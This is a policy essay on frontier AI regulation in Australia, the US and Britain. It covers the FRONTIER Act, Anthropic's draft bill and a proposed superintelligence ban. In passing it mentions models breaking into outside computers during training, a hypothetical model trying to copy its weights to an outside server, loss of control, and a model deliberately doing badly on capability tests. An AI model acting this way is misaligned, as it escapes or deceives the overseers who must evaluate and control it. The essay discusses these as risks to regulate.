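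Reviewers may also demand the wrong kind of proof. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and the Australian Consumer Law* reports that Treasury rejected special consumer provisions for AI because nobody had demonstrated gaps that would justify structural change. That standard is reasonable for faulty goods, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the best available evidence of a legal gap is a plausible scenario and a careful reading of the law.

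## Whether new law is needed, and of what kind

In December 2025 the Australian government planned to rely on existing law to deal with AI. Eleven months later it announced six new duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed a power to halt dangerous models and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The case for any of these laws depends on five premises:

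1. The risk of catastrophe from developing frontier models is material.
2. Existing law does not require developers to reduce that risk in advance.
3. Penalties and compensation after the event cannot replace prevention.
4. Legislators can write a workable rule.
5. The rule's benefits would exceed its costs, including the cost of development moving abroad.

How much evidence each premise needs depends on the proposed rule. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden, so even a modest risk could justify it. A ban would be far more burdensome and needs much stronger evidence, especially for the first and last premises.

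### Is the risk material?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and estimates of the risk are mostly opinions. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* mentions an Anthropic employee among the experts who put the chance of superintelligence wiping out humanity above 10%. Nobody can check that figure against past cases. A sceptic can also argue that if any chance of an enormous loss justified new law, legislators would have to act on every frightening story.

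The better reply relies on actual incidents instead of the 10% figure. Models have already broken into outside organisations' computers during training and testing, and their developers didn't always notice. These incidents show that the first steps towards a loss of control can happen, but not that the later steps would follow or that anyone would die. That seems enough to justify precautions of moderate cost, though people can still reasonably disagree about a ban.

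### Does existing law already require prevention?

The best objection to the second premise is that the general workplace safety duty probably already makes it an offence to run a dangerous model with poor containment. California also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

Existing law does leave gaps, though narrower ones than the premise suggests. The workplace duty doesn't make a developer tell anyone before it starts a dangerous training run, and California sets no minimum standard for the framework. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including weak controls on training and internal deployment. It somewhat overstates one of them, a lack of powers to halt deployment, because British safety inspectors can already stop work that risks serious injury. The committee is more convincing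 about access to models. It points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation, so it can't require them to show it a model before release or report an incident.

### Could penalties and compensation do the job?

One objection to new law is that the prospect of paying damages already makes companies careful, but that incentive stops growing once the possible harm exceeds everything a company owns. Compulsory insurance or a government fee based on risk could supply some of the missing incentive. But either would require new legislation, so the best version of this objection is an argument about what the new law should contain.

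### Can anyone write a workable rule?

Nobody knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe, so a statute can't tell developers how to do it. Technical definitions also go out of date. Under the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the training-compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods produced an equally dangerous model with compute below the threshold, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

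Developers can take many useful precautions without solving that problem. They already know how to restrict access to weights, monitor training runs and report intrusions. It is much harder to write a rule about how safe a model must be. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

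Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes a cost-benefit test. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model fails. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree by that much. The test also lets benefits to a company's customers offset a risk to people who never agreed to take it.

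### Would the benefits exceed the costs?

A strict rule in one country could send developers to another with weaker rules. Suppose a law halves the risk from the developers that stay, while those that leave become one and a half times as risky as before. If a fifth of development leaves, total risk still falls by 30%. If half leaves, the law achieves nothing:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

How many developers would leave a country to avoid its law depends partly on which activity triggers the law. A developer can avoid a rule about training by moving its computers abroad, but it would still have to meet a condition on selling in that country. American law has less of this problem because so many leading developers are American, although Congress would still worry about falling behind China.

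There is little evidence about how developers would respond. Computer Weekly reported that Anthropic had linked its planned Australian investments to clarity about copyright and its legal obligations. A new statute could provide that clarity, so the report is not evidence that any regulation would drive the company away, though a company would prefer light obligations. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), nobody has published an estimate of what the Australian duties would cost. The fifth premise is plausible for cheap measures such as incident reports, but mostly guesswork for anything stricter.

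### Relying on existing laws and regulators

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws and regulators, an approach the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, also favours. General laws already apply, while a new statute could take years. Existing regulators also know their industries. A health regulator, for example, is more likely than a new AI agency to understand hospitals. A law designed around this year's models may fit next year's badly, and legislatures are slow to repeal laws.

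Some evidence supported the consumer part of the plan. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* cites the Treasury review's finding that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for other goods and services. The government also left room to change the plan, saying it would study the risks of advanced AI "to inform when and how to respond".

Waiting for evidence is reasonable if the evidence reaches the people who are waiting. In the Medicare case, it took 83 days to do so. Even someone who thinks the existing duties are adequate therefore has good reason to want one new law, a requirement to report such incidents.

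### Regulating uses and impacts

A second group accepts that some new law is needed but would apply it to what people do with AI. The safety priorities that the Attorney-General's Department set out in July 2026 mostly take this approach. They include stronger privacy law, workplace protections, a "digital duty of care" requiring companies to design their services safely, and possible consumer rules on surveillance pricing, where a shop uses what it knows about a customer to set that customer's price.

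Rules on the use of AI are attractive because officials can observe the harm. They can count wrong diagnoses or unfair loan refusals without predicting what a model might do in two years. The same model may be harmless in a spelling tool and dangerous in an intensive care unit, so a rule about the model would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Rules on use can also cover a foreign model that anyone can download, even if its developer ignores Australian law.

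But nobody is using a model in the ordinary sense while it trains, and once a stolen model has a user, that user may be a criminal in another country. Rules on development can coexist with rules on use. According to the sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI.

### Australia's six duties

On 15 July 2026, before the government knew about the Medicare incident, Albanese announced in *AI in Australia's interests* a set of mandatory Australian Standards for AI and an office in the Prime Minister's department to coordinate them. He regretted that the world had not limited social media a decade earlier, and argued that Australia should set its terms before AI companies had finished building there. But he said the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia might then lose the investment altogether.

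The standards were mainly about data centres and copyright. *AI in Australia's interests*, a joint release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised a single framework for large data centres and AI training, with rules on electricity, water and the use of Australian creative works, but mentioned safety only briefly. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors told Cyber Daily that the standards should go beyond energy and water, because Australia could also set requirements for testing and securing any frontier model trained there.

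The Medicare disclosure followed in September. On 12 October a parliamentary committee sent Albanese early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarised. The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies, and early access to new models for the security agencies as a condition of training in Australia. The plan also included mandatory incident reporting, which was easier to propose because OpenAI had already told the committee that it would support this.

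The government announced its plan on 10 November. A frontier developer operating in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- follow updated standards as the technology changes.

White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the plan as the government's response to the Medicare incident, which is largely right, though the July speech shows that ministers were already willing to legislate. The incident seems to have changed what they wanted to legislate about. It also gave them an example that voters could understand. Many Australians were at the time questioning the companies' ethics and their data centres' demand for power, according to The Straits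 Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

The strongest argument for duties like these is that they assign the work to the people who can do it. Careful developers also say they already do most of what the duties require, so a law would mainly affect careless companies and those tempted to skip precautions when racing competitors.

The effect of Australia's planned standards depends largely on details the government hasn't announced. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the standards will apply to all frontier companies "operating in Australia". If that includes companies that only sell there, the security duty could cover a model being trained in California. If it means having staff or computers in Australia, some developers could easily avoid the duty. The regulator would be able to impose significant penalties,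 but the government hasn't said whether the regulator could order a company to stop training.

The parliamentary committee's final report followed later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee supported a safety regulator and proposed a permanent committee to monitor AI. Its members also want more frontier AI training in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

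### The FRONTIER Act

Federal policy in the United States still relies heavily on voluntary cooperation. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government reviews of new frontier models shortly before Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill. They later replaced the draft with the shorter FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

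The duties increase with the size of the developer, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains:

| Developer | Size, over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model it deploys, and report critical safety incidents |
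| Large frontier | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

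The government would license the verifiers, not the models, so a developer wouldn't need permission to start training. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

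This would fill several gaps in state law. Unlike in California, unauthorised access to a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would loss of control. (The bill's definitions don't say what loss of control means, which is likely to cause arguments.)

A model that had twice tried to copy its weights to an outside server would be a harder case. A provisional order could stop the remaining three weeks of training, but the Secretary would first have to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does. Two failed attempts might not be enough evidence of one.

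The revenue test is a weakness when the risk doesn't depend on how a model is used. Suppose a start-up has spent $4 billion trying to build superhuman AI and has sold nothing. It would meet the spending test for a large developer but not the revenue test. It would have to report incidents, and the Secretary could halt its work, but it wouldn't need a safety framework, an audit or a verifier. A company that never means to release its model is quite likely to be in this position.

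The sponsors argue that the size tests protect small companies. Co-sponsor Scott Peters, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a patchwork of fifty state laws. States could no longer impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers for catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a critic of the earlier draft who said it would block responsible state laws and give a few billionaires free rein. The FRONTIER Act has more substance than the state laws it would replace, so the trade looks better than that criticism suggests. But if federal officials enforced the act weakly, California could no longer compensate with its own law.

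### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, federal officials could prevent the release or use of a model only where they foresaw an imminent risk of harm above the same limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

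The draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who decides whether to halt a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide under the draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the courts review the order afterwards. A power over "release or use" might cover internal use, but it doesn't obviously cover training.

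The checks would also be weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. Critics disliked the payments, but the FRONTIER Act also lets large developers pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act is stronger mainly because a verifier must show it is independent of the industry to get a licence, and can lose it if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

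A good argument for requiring a judge's approval is that an administration could misuse a broad power over "unsafe" models to punish a company. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Defense Department in February. A court hearing makes such abuse harder. It also takes time, which matters if a model is escaping, although judges can grant urgent orders within hours.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill puts the company's business interests ahead of safety and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second criticism also applies partly to the FRONTIER Act, because its emergency order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had defended its proposals as sensible policies that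 Congress should adopt. After the backlash, it promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported on 23 September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution.

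The best case for a ban rests on the claim that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people. If that is true, requiring developers to prove such a system safe would ban it in practice, while accepting weaker proof would let them build something nobody can reliably control. An emergency order might also be useless once the system existed, because the system might be able to stop anyone from carrying it out. Governments have banned whole lines of development before, including biological weapons, without waiting for an accident to show which ones were too dangerous.

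The case against a ban is that it would give up benefits, possibly including cures for major diseases, to avoid a danger, when nobody can yet estimate the size of either. An American ban would also do little about a project in China unless China agreed to one. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. This is sensible, but it might take longer than the development they want to stop.

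### Testing the definition

Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers a system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

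The first part doesn't say which humans to compare the system with, or how broad the range must be. Whether the best public models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, meet it depends almost entirely on how a court fills in those details.

| Human comparison | Would the definition cover these models? |
|---|---|
| An average adult, on many kinds of written task | Almost certainly |
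| A trained professional, on separate problems in mathematics, coding and similar fields | Probably |
| A trained professional, doing whole projects to an employer's standard | Probably not yet |
| The best person in nearly every field | No |

The evidence for the middle rows is mixed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test that few mathematicians could do well on. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

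On the broadest reading, the ban would therefore cover products already in everyday use, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors probably don't intend this, because superintelligence usually means something far beyond human ability, and "match" sets a much lower bar. American courts tend to interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and they can strike down a law too vague for people to know what it forbids. A prosecutor might lose a case against a company over today's models, but the company's lawyers and investors would still have to worry about the risk of prosecution.

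The phrase "easily be modified" is also unclear. A customer can connect a model to new tools in an afternoon, while retraining it may cost millions of dollars, but a large company might find both easy.

The second part of the definition is closer to what people fear. No public evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 or Astra could disempower humanity. But nobody can safely test that ability directly, so an official would have to infer it from lesser skills such as hacking, deception and planning. A court might also have to decide whether a model that could run an effective propaganda campaign was able to "undermine" the government.

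A ban on *developing* superintelligence would also be hard to apply, because a developer may not know what a training run will produce until it is over. The pause on advanced development would handle this better, since it would apply before anyone had to classify the result, but it would still need a definition of "advanced".

Legislators could improve the definition by specifying a group of people to compare AI with and a list of tasks, or by banning particular abilities, such as designing a more capable successor without human help. The agency could update the list. Developers could then test for the abilities before continuing development, although a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by defining the harms instead. This approach is easier to apply, but it sets no point at which development must stop for good.

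### Britain and the case for international principles first

In Britain, Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government answered that this was not the right approach. A bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without government support.

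In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's December article *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents.

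There are good reasons for that order. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British statute would have limited effect on them. A country that legislates alone may also have to rewrite its law to fit a later agreement, or may drive away companies it wants to influence.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts the point about foreign developers but still recommends domestic measures in the short and medium term. Its November 2026 report suggests combining targeted rules, a statutory duty to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The committee has the stronger argument, at least for reporting and access to models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law could apply to some frontier work now. A government must also be able to inspect developers at home before it can assure other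 governments that those developers are keeping to an agreement.

### What evidence would change minds

A few more years without a catastrophe would do little to settle disagreements about the size of the risk. If the true risk were 2% a year, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 90%. If it were 0.2% a year, the chance would be about 99%. These chances are so close that people who disagree now would have little reason to agree after five such years. Near misses are more informative because they are more common.

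The case for relying on existing law would be much stronger if a regulator won a workplace safety prosecution over a badly contained training run that hurt nobody. It would be much weaker if a court rejected such a prosecution because the duty didn't apply. People who prefer to regulate uses should change their minds if serious harm keeps starting inside developers' own computers, and those who want rules on models should reconsider if nearly all of it comes from released products.

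The state laws will provide a test of duties on developers. If incident reports in California, New York and Illinois lead companies to fix problems, Australia's plan will look well chosen. If companies report the same failure repeatedly and keep training, the case for a power to stop them will be stronger. That case would be weaker if officials had used such a power against a company they disliked, or if evaluators repeatedly raised alarms over models that proved harmless.

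Supporters of a ban would have less reason for one if outside experts repeatedly failed to defeat the controls on increasingly capable models, and if the same controls kept working on models more capable than the experts. Opponents of a ban ought to reconsider if a developer lost control of a model and couldn't regain it, even if the model did no serious damage, or if AI systems began designing their successors faster than people could test them.
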